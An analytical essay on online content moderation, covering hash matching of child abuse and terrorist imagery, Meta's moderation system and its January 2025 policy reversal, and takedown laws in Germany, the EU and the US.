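In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That is still a small number compared with the 317,101 new items of all kinds that it added to its hash list that year. Realistic AI images also go on the list once analysts find them. Platforms can then block further copies, but an offender who can generate new images has less need of copies.

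NCMEC's figures look far more dramatic but need more careful interpretation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible abuse material in training data, and none of them contained information that investigators could act on. The rise is still steep without Amazon's reports, since more than 182,000 of the others concerned offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such images.

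Platforms also seem to be bad at recognising AI images. From 2023 to 2025 NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had marked only about 11,000 that way. Investigators need to know whether there is a real child to rescue. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that realistic synthetic images use up forensic resources, and that AI editing can remove details from real pictures that would have helped police identify the child.

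### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 the gunman killed 51 people and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views. No viewer reported it, and Facebook's classifiers missed it. Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, explained that the company needed thousands of examples to train a classifier to detect such videos and had very few. He added that if the system mistook streamed video games for real shootings, the false alarms could make real shootings harder to find.

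The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after it had been viewed about 4,000 times. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Hash matching could not have helped up to this point because the video was new. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) describes how Facebook then hashed the original so that its software would remove similar-looking uploads. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed roughly 300,000 after users had posted them.

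About one in five of the copies Facebook found therefore got past the automatic check. The true share was higher, since the count leaves out copies Facebook never found. Neither post gives the number of views the 300,000 copies received, though Facebook considers views a better measure than the number of copies.

Rosen blamed the variety of versions. Facebook eventually found more than 800 that were visually distinct. A group of people kept re-editing the video to get it past the software, but many others evaded the matching unintentionally. They filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or shared a clip that a website had cut and reformatted. Each edit or re-recording changed the picture, and after enough changes the hash was too different from the original's to match. Facebook responded by also comparing soundtracks, which often stayed the same when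 the picture changed.

It also shared the variants through GIFCT so that other companies could block them. Based on the percentages in GIFCT's report, its list had roughly 90,000 hashes related to Christchurch by the end of 2024. The list has more than five hashes for each distinct item, so there were probably far fewer distinct versions.

A year after the attack, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight versions still on Facebook, all apparently there since shortly after the shooting. Eight is very few compared with 1.5 million, but it is still surprising that a small watchdog group found copies Facebook had missed for a year.

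Facebook's effort made the video much harder to come across on its platform. Anyone determined to find it could still look elsewhere, and a great many people learned from news coverage that it existed.

### Wrongful matches and secret lists

Wrongly matching someone's picture with a known abuse image usually does more harm than wrongly removing a joke or song. The platform may close the person's account and report them to the authorities. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note documented cases with severe consequences for the people concerned. Even users who win an appeal can spend a long time without their accounts and personal files, and the suspicion may damage their reputations.

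Outsiders have little chance of finding errors in the lists themselves. One limitation of the method, according to Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, is the need to trust databases that are difficult to scrutinise. Secrecy is hard to avoid for child abuse images because checking a list properly means looking at illegal pictures. NCMEC's three reviews are a partial substitute for outside scrutiny.

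Secrecy is harder to defend for terrorist content, because people disagree more about what belongs on the list. About 91% of GIFCT's hashes have a label for the type of behaviour, and around three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Whether a video glorifies an attack or documents it can depend on who posts it and what they write beside it, and the hash doesn't record either. Members can tell each other when they disagree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. A company may also have deleted the original by the time someone questions the hash. GIFCT commissioned outside researchers to suggest improvements and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out their recommendations during 2025.

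The scope of a list can also grow. GIFCT's list originally covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After Christchurch, it expanded to include attackers' footage of their own violence, and later their manifestos. Each addition was easy to justify, but Steinebach points out that PhotoDNA works on any kind of picture, so whoever controls the list could use the same system to look for other material.

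This worry dominates the dispute over private messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot check its pictures. The UK and the European Union have proposed client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks a picture before it is encrypted. Supporters argue that without it, encryption blocks the best tool for finding known abuse images. Critics reply that it would put surveillance software on everyone's phone and that governments could later extend it to political dissent or journalists' sources.

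In 2021, Apple planned a version of this for photographs that users store on iCloud. Its engineers said the company would act only after an account had around 30 matches, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism. Requiring many matches greatly reduces the risk from random errors, but it does not answer the objection that someone might add other kinds of picture to the list. Almost everyone involved agreed that the images were illegal, but they disagreed about where software should look for them.

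### Four conditions of success

Hash matching works well for child abuse images largely because of conditions that have little to do with the software.

There is near-universal agreement that child abuse images are illegal, so a host that removes them faces no revolt like the one at Digg, and no lawful audience defends them. The Christchurch video was less clear-cut. Broadcasters showed parts of it, and some people shared it to condemn the killer. Facebook banned even short extracts in news reports, a rule that others could reasonably dispute. There is much less agreement about AI models without safeguards, which many people use for lawful purposes.

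Matching also requires the item to stay much the same. Someone who wants a particular picture wants it to look like that picture, so most copies remain close enough to the original for a perceptual hash to recognise. The Christchurch video was harder to match because even a shaky recording of a television screen still showed the attack. A derivative of an AI model can differ much more from the original and still do the same job. Some companies already block known models made to produce abuse images, according to *Position* (2026), but the exact hashes suited to a list of such models recognise only unchanged files.

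Hash matching needs a trusted organisation to maintain the list of hashes. Companies accept hashes from NCMEC and the IWF without seeing the original images, because both employ trained analysts and have no commercial interest in what a platform removes. GIFCT depends more on its members' judgement, and their definitions of terrorism differ. No organisation has standing comparable to that of NCMEC or the IWF to decide which AI models are too dangerous to host.

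Finally, enough hosts have to take part. A few companies carry much of the world's traffic, which helps. More than 2,000 companies are registered to report to NCMEC, but five sent over 75% of companies' reports in 2025. Smaller and foreign hosts are harder to reach. The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, says removal can take up to 41 days in a country without a member hotline and as little as 1.4 days in a country with one. A single host outside the system can keep an item available to everyone, as the file-sharing site did with the Christchurch video before Facebook knew about it.

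## Meta's moderation of speech and its reversal in 2025

Almost everyone agrees that platforms should remove pictures of child abuse. Meta, which runs the largest private moderation system in the world, also has to rule on insults, rumours, political slogans and medical advice, and its users disagree about these with the company and with each other. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the system had been removing too much and would now remove less. The years before and after that announcement are good evidence of what a rich company can achieve by spending money on moderation when people dispute the rules.

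### Money and reviewers

Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 US election (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*). It had 40,000 people on this work, up from 35,000 two years before, counting the outside contractors who do much of the reviewing. In 2025 it still had about 40,000, of whom about 15,000 review content, but Meta's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report for Facebook* (2025), written for Singapore's regulator, put its spending at over $30 billion in a decade.

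According to Meta (2026), its revenue was $60.8 billion in the three months to June 2026, about twice the $30 billion it spent on safety and security over a decade. Meta doesn't say how much of that $30 billion went to moderation, but even a small fraction would be far more than a model hub like Civitai could afford.

Moderation has also harmed the reviewers. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had reviewed posts for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company, saying that constant exposure to videos of rape, murder and suicide had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states. Each was to get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosed condition could claim up to $50,000. Facebook also agreed to provide more counselling and to let reviewers watch videos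 in black and white with the sound off. People who test whether image models make violent or abusive pictures may need similar protection.

Meta now wants software to do much of this work. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that supply reviewers, and says tools built on large language models would replace them. In a statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Meta said the new systems suit repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still review some content.

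In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the cut in human review could exceed 90% by the end of the year, but only for certain formats. Human reviewers have usually handled appeals.

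Automation may spare moderators from watching the worst videos, but they are also losing their jobs. The contractor Covalen, which had about 2,000 employees in Dublin, put about 700 jobs there at risk in April 2026, after 300 redundancies late in 2025. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) links the cuts to Meta's new strategy and records a one-day strike in May, partly over redundancy pay.

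### How a small error rate produces many wrong removals

Suppose that users publish N posts a day and that a share v of them break the rules. The system removes a share d of the posts that break the rules (the detection rate), and it also removes a share f of the posts that don't (the false-alarm rate). Then:

wrongful removals = N × (1 − v) × f

share of removals that are right = v × d / (v × d + (1 − v) × f)

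If a platform gets a billion posts a day and 0.5% break the rules, a system that catches 90% of those and wrongly removes only one innocent post in a thousand makes 4.5 million correct removals and 995,000 wrong ones. About 18% of its removals are mistakes, because innocent posts far outnumber bad ones.

The table compares this with a more cautious system and with a rarer kind of violation. All the rates are invented for illustration.

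| Case, with a billion posts a day | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations missed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% violate; 90% detected; 0.1% false alarms | 4,500,000 | 995,000 | 500,000 | 82% |
| 0.5% violate; 70% detected; 0.03% false alarms | 3,500,000 | 298,500 | 1,500,000 | 92% |
| 0.05% violate; 90% detected; 0.1% false alarms | 450,000 | 999,500 | 50,000 | 31% |

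The cautious system makes 70% fewer wrongful removals but misses three times as many violations. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but with a given classifier, the company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

In the last row, the software is as good as in the first, but most of its removals are wrong because what it looks for is ten times rarer. Model hubs could face the same problem. Suppose 3,000 of a hub's 3 million models were dangerous, and an automatic test caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 2,700 dangerous models and 30,000 harmless ones. A hub could use such a test to choose models for human review, but it could hardly delete everything the test flagged.

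Meta's own estimates are close to the first two rows. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct at the end of June 2026.

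Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This sounds much better than Meta's other figure, but the two are compatible, because wrongful removals in the table's first row are also just under 0.1% of all posts. For every 100 billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals in a quarter, or more than a million a day. Meta's rate is lower, but the company doesn't state by how much. Software faults can also raise the rate sharply, and late in 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

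Both measures count a removal as a success when reviewers correctly apply one of Meta's rules, even if most users think that rule is absurd.

### Masnick's impossibility theorem

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argued in 2019 that nobody can moderate content well at scale. He half-jokingly called this Masnick's Impossibility Theorem, after a result in economics about voting. He wrote that any large system will frustrate very large numbers of people and will never match anyone's idea of the proper level of moderation.

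Part of his argument is arithmetic like that above. If people upload 350 million photographs to Facebook in a day and the company judges 99.9% of them correctly, it still gets 350,000 wrong. Journalists and politicians can then find plenty of outrageous examples. He also thought that even a system without such errors would anger people. People whose posts are removed usually think the posts should have stayed up. Many decisions also depend on context or taste, so two careful reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken.

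Masnick's claim that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense, and it depends heavily on what "well" means. If it means satisfying everyone, then courts and schools can't do their work well either. Masnick also said that companies could do better and should try. His argument works best as a warning against judging a system by its worst decisions or expecting a bigger budget to end the complaints. It is a weak argument against hash matching of known child abuse images.

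Model hubs host three million models, far fewer than the number of posts on Facebook each day, so scale is a smaller problem for them, but there is just as much disagreement about what should be allowed.

### Did removing vaccine misinformation work?

Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the ban to false claims about vaccines in general. By August 2021 it had removed more than 20 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation from Facebook and Instagram since the start of the pandemic, but that figure doesn't measure whether people engaged with less of the material. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski et al., 2023) examined that question.

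The researchers collected roughly two years of posts from public Facebook pages and groups, some opposed to vaccines and some in favour. Using a comparative interrupted time series, they measured the trend before the policy, projected it forward to estimate what would have happened without the policy, and compared the projection with what did happen. The provaccine pages and groups served as a comparison because events such as the arrival of the first vaccines would have affected both sides.

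Facebook removed antivaccine pages, groups and posts, but the researchers found no fall in overall engagement (likes, comments and shares) with antivaccine content. The remaining content contained more misinformation, was more politically polarised and was more likely to appear in users' news feeds. Links to unreliable websites and to rival social networks became more common. Facebook also removed some provaccine content.

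Broniatowski and colleagues blamed Facebook's design. One organiser can run several pages and groups, and followers who want the material will look for it in more than one place. If Facebook closes a group, the same people can meet on a page that is still open. This displacement within a single platform happened even though Facebook controlled every page and group involved, which is much more control than a model hub has.

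The study can't prove that removal achieved nothing. Interest in vaccines rose sharply just as the policy began, so without removals engagement might have risen more than projected. The data came from CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts that the company closed in 2024, so they leave out private groups and messages. Likes are also a poor measure of whether people refused a vaccine. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing 20 million items must have made a large difference.

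### The Oversight Board

By the late 2010s, people had used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and foreign governments had used it to try to influence elections. More accurate moderation would not have answered the resulting accusations against Facebook, and many critics concluded that one company should not be making such decisions alone. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, write that the company "wanted out of the hotseat" and created the Oversight Board, on which they both sit.

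The Board began taking cases in 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries, and they judge Meta's decisions partly against international human rights law. Facebook initially put $130 million into a trust to fund the Board, so that the company could not cut off the money over a ruling it disliked. Meta has to obey the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's broader recommendations.

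The best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him but said the company could not impose an indefinite suspension, because its rules did not provide for one. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. The Board made the company follow a procedure, but few of Trump's supporters or opponents seem to have changed their minds about the result.

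Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility is a weak commitment, so the figure probably makes Meta look more responsive than it is. Meta has made some concrete changes. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* records that the rate at which Meta notifies users rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, a penalty that most users would mind more than losing a post.

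Carozza and Nossel credit Meta with being the only social media company willing to accept meaningful outside oversight. They have an interest in saying so, but Meta's rivals have indeed set up nothing with powers comparable to those of its Oversight Board. The Board's weakness is that it decides few cases while Meta writes the rules. Meta rewrote many of those rules at once in January 2025. In April the Board complained that Meta had done so hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of the effect on human rights.

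### Government pressure and the right to moderate

People may also stop accepting a platform's rules if they suspect that a government is behind them. Governments can act openly, through laws that require takedown. Meta restricted over 27 million items in particular countries under local law in the second half of 2025. US critics were more concerned about private requests. During the pandemic, White House and public health officials repeatedly and sometimes angrily urged Facebook and other platforms to act against posts about Covid-19.

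Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had in effect censored Americans through private companies. A district judge and an appeals court largely agreed. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a platform to restrict their posts or was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and Facebook had tightened some of its rules before the officials got involved. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that the evidence of coercion was strong and that the Court had avoided its duty.

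Two months later Zuckerberg wrote to the chair of the House Judiciary Committee that officials had pressed Meta for months to censor some Covid-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not speaking out more, but he also wrote that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own. Both statements can be true, because a company that depends on a government's goodwill may do what officials want without receiving an order. This is why claims that government pressure caused a removal are so hard to prove in court.

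In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the companies were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. To guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook chooses and arranges the posts in its main feed, it creates its own expressive product, as a newspaper editor does. The First Amendment protects that product, she wrote, and a state may not interfere just because it wants a different balance of opinions.

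After *Moody*, a platform in the United States has a strong legal claim to set its own rules for a feed. The Court did not decide whether this extends to other services, including private messages. It is unclear whether a model hub's catalogue is more like an edited feed or a warehouse. Even where a platform has the legal right to set rules, people can still reject them as unfair, as Meta knew well by 2024.

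### The announcement of January 2025

Zuckerberg explained the change in a video on 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), he presents it as a return to the company's roots in free expression and complains that "governments and legacy media have pushed to censor more and more".

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, under which outside organisations rated posts and Facebook showed those rated false to fewer people. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear if people who usually disagree find them helpful. It dropped several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Meta also planned to stop keeping discussion of current events out of its recommendations.

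The change to automatic detection probably affected more posts. Meta's software would still search for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait for a user report and require more confidence before removing a post. Zuckerberg said the company would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals. This moved Meta from the first row of the table towards the second.

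Free-speech groups welcomed Meta's changes. The US group FIRE noted that they closely followed its recommendations from the year before. EFF (2025) was more guarded. It welcomed Meta's admission that automatic flagging had caused many mistakes, including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would apply the lighter rules evenly, not just to heated topics in US politics. It also defended fact-checking as one way to answer falsehoods without censoring them.

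Critics thought Meta was giving in to the new president, Donald Trump. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* singled out Meta's plan to move moderation teams from California to Texas, supposedly to counter a perception of bias. Meta had always had moderators in Texas, and Zuckerberg set the policies himself regardless of where the staff worked. Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg.

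Zuckerberg's account and Platformer's both describe Meta changing how it treated millions of people's posts after pressure from politicians. They disagree about which politicians applied the pressure and which change followed from it. Users who had trusted the old rules learned that Zuckerberg could replace them in a morning, which also gave users who had distrusted those rules some reason to wonder how long the new ones would last.

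### What the figures show since

Removals and mistakes both fell. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that there were 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, and that removals in some categories fell by as much as half. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

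Social Media Today objected that a company that enforces less will make fewer mistakes for that reason alone. For example, if Meta went from 100 removals with 15% wrong to 50 removals with 9% wrong, its mistakes would fall by 70%, from 15 to 4.5. They would halve even if the error rate stayed at 15%. A large fall in mistakes can therefore come with only a modest gain in accuracy, though it still benefits the people whose posts stayed up.

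Meta's defenders can point to prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking the rules. If the old system had been blocking a large amount of such content, prevalence should have risen sharply when Meta relaxed it. Engadget quotes the company as saying that prevalence "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas" in the first quarter after the change. Meta reported much the same for late 2025 and the first half of 2026. In one category, adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta also kept up enforcement in some areas, removing over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025.

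Violent and graphic content is the clear exception. On Facebook it made up 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024, about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and 0.19–0.20% by the third. It fell to 0.15–0.16% after Meta adjusted its detection software, then rose to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the reversal. Meta attributes the latest rise to world events. Wars and attacks do produce more violent footage, but the earlier dip shows that detection also affects the figures, and the published data don't separate the two causes.

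Critics had expected worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that Meta could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That estimate was based on what the new policy allowed, and the 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct show that Meta did not stop enforcement altogether. The critics' better argument is that prevalence counts only content that breaks the current rules. If Meta permits an insult it used to ban, views of that insult no longer count. Users could therefore be seeing more of what Meta would have removed in 2024, even if the prevalence of hateful conduct stays flat.

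Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. Instagram's figure for nudity appeared to rise at the end of 2025 because the company had trained its reviewers differently, which affected how they labelled the samples. In March 2026 Meta said its next reports would also reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. Small changes between reports may therefore reflect changes in method.

Outside researchers could settle part of the dispute by sampling posts from before and after January 2025 and judging them all by the 2024 rules. They would also need to know how many people saw each post. Meta says it expanded access to its Content Library, the successor to CrowdTangle, in the second half of 2025, which may make such a study possible for public posts.

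## Takedown required by law in Germany, the European Union and the United States

Meta's users had no vote on the rules that Zuckerberg replaced in January 2025. People have more reason to accept a law, because an elected parliament passes it and a court can overrule the officials who apply it. A law can also force a company to explain its decisions. Germany tried removal deadlines and fines, the European Union gave users procedural rights, and the United States ordered platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within two days of a request.

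### Germany's deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove a post that was "manifestly" unlawful and usually seven days if the case was less clear. A post was unlawful under the act if it broke any of about twenty provisions of the criminal code, such as those on insult and incitement to hatred. A company that systematically mishandled complaints risked a fine of up to €50 million.

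Parliament wrote the rules, but company reviewers still made the first decision about what was legal, and they had to make it quickly. Critics expected them to remove too much, since the law punished a company for leaving up unlawful posts but not for deleting lawful ones.

The first figures did not suggest that companies were removing posts in a panic. Twitter found a reason to act on only about 11% of reported items, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Supporters and opponents of the law still disagreed about whether companies were removing too much, and the figures could not settle the question because they don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. In *Evaluation des NetzDG*, written for the German justice ministry, Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020) concluded that systematic over-removal remained speculation until someone comprehensively reviewed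 the content itself.

Facebook largely avoided the law's procedure. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* describes how the company made the official complaint form hard to fill in and instead removed vast amounts of content under its own community standards, which reduced its exposure to fines. German users could therefore lose posts under a private rule even though a statute covered the subject. The study also found that the law had not significantly changed what Google and Twitter did.

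NetzDG's two-million-user threshold also exempted smaller services. An article in *JUSTICE*, a magazine for Jewish lawyers, reports signs that incitement moved to services the law didn't cover, mainly the Russian network VK and the messaging app Telegram, which rarely deleted even clearly illegal posts. The article doesn't measure how many people moved. Germany repealed most of NetzDG in 2024, when the EU's DSA replaced it.

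### Reasons and appeals in the EU

Under the DSA, a host that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. Most of its other duties concern how the host makes moderation decisions. The host must give the affected user a statement of reasons for each restriction, and online platforms must also send a copy to a public database. Users can appeal to the platform and then to an outside dispute body. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic" risks from their services and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it cannot easily ban them. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes a very high threshold for a ban, essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved.

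The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.7 billion decisions by 365 platforms over a recent 180-day period, or more than 20 million a day. Software made 42% of them without human involvement. Many of the decisions concern goods for sale rather than opinions, since unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most common grounds.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, which should have described the same decisions. The figures for Facebook and Instagram were fairly close, but YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative and entered only about 170,000 in the database. X reported nearly 21 million such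 actions and had no matching entries. Half of the entries X did submit arrived more than a month after the decision.

The data on automation are also contradictory. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labeled no database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out this contradiction. The true share of automated decisions is therefore probably higher than 42%.

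YouTube reported that its software had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall, or detection rate, of 0.15%. These figures imply that about 1.1% of the items tested broke the rules and that the software missed almost all of them. YouTube may have used an unusual definition, but a regulator who read only the accuracy figure would have learned very little about how well the software detected violations.

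Even a correct entry doesn't allow an outsider to check a decision, because the database describes the decision without including the post.

Appeals give users more practical help. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, compared with the 30% that the Commission reported for the Act's first two years. TikTok's rate was 46% and YouTube's was less than 10%. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviews were careless. YouTube also issued 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, which may discourage some users with valid complaints from appealing.

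Very few users take their disputes to outside bodies, which received about 15,000 in the same six months. These bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided, but that percentage mostly reflects default rulings. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026 were default rulings, made without seeing the content. When the Centre's reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. YouTube at first sent no content, telling Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, but has since supplied some.

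Winning may not help the user much either, because the rulings are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. The content ended up as the body had recommended in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Two User Rights employees co-wrote the article and naturally want platforms to comply, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

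### Judging the service as a whole

The duty to assess systemic risk doesn't depend on a dispute about any one post. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission said that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, millions of which had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers' identities and exchange warning signs with banks. Both steps could stop a scam before a reviewer sees the advertisement. Meta can still contest the finding.

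The Commission had been milder in an earlier report on systemic risks, which listed serious problems but judged the platforms' measures effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. Companies write the first version of these assessments themselves, so a regulator needs outside evidence to notice what they left out.

### The fine on X and the charge of censorship

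The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, against X, for breaching transparency duties rather than for failing to remove posts. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes the breaches, which included paid blue checkmarks that deceived users and an advertising archive that researchers could not use properly.

The US government nevertheless denounced it as part of a wider use of the DSA for censorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report to EU regulators under DSA*. Its request to join X's case at the EU's General Court made different arguments. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory, looked behind X's corporate structure to hold Musk liable, and drew in his unrelated companies.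 A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. This is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach the General Court, so the ruling will matter to other companies with a single powerful owner, though it may barely address censorship.

There is a stronger argument for the American charge than the X case. A regulator that can fine a company 6% of its turnover for failing to reduce loosely defined risks may influence what the company removes without ordering it to remove any specific post. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* made the same complaint about private requests from US officials. A global company may also find it simpler to apply the more cautious rule everywhere, including to Americans, who don't elect the European Parliament.

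The European Commission defends the DSA as a restraint on platforms. In its November 2025 evaluation, it wrote that the law rests on transparency, accountability and the rule of law. It also points to users' successful appeals. Some campaigners want more enforcement. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, presents the year's cases as a test of the companies' risk assessments, particularly on children's safety and addictive design.

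The Commission also cites its finding that 99% of decisions enforce the platforms' own terms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision recorded under a platform's terms can also involve illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest record content that breaks both the law and their terms as a breach of terms. Of the decisions Snapchat made under its terms, it marked 28.9% as also involving illegal content. As with Facebook in Germany, removals made under legal pressure can appear in the statistics as the company's free choice. That doesn't prove the American charge, because platforms would remove scams and pornography without the DSA, and many of their rules predate it.

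Outside appeals can lead to speech being removed as well as restored. In the cases where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it ruled about 300 times that a platform had wrongly removed something and more than 1,300 times that a platform had wrongly left something up, mostly in cases concerning hate speech. The reviewers were applying the platforms' own rules, and the people who complained were presumably satisfied, but an American critic could fairly call this a system for getting more posts removed. The centre's default rulings, made without seeing the content, mostly favoured people who wanted their accounts back.

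### Two days to remove an intimate image

The US Take It Down Act is much narrower. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a request needs: a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. The platform must also remove any identical copies it knows of. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

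Victims had reason to want a firmer rule. EU platforms must prioritise reports from Point de Contact, a French organisation. Hosts removed 97% of the illegal content it reported in 2025 but only 64% of the intimate images, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026).

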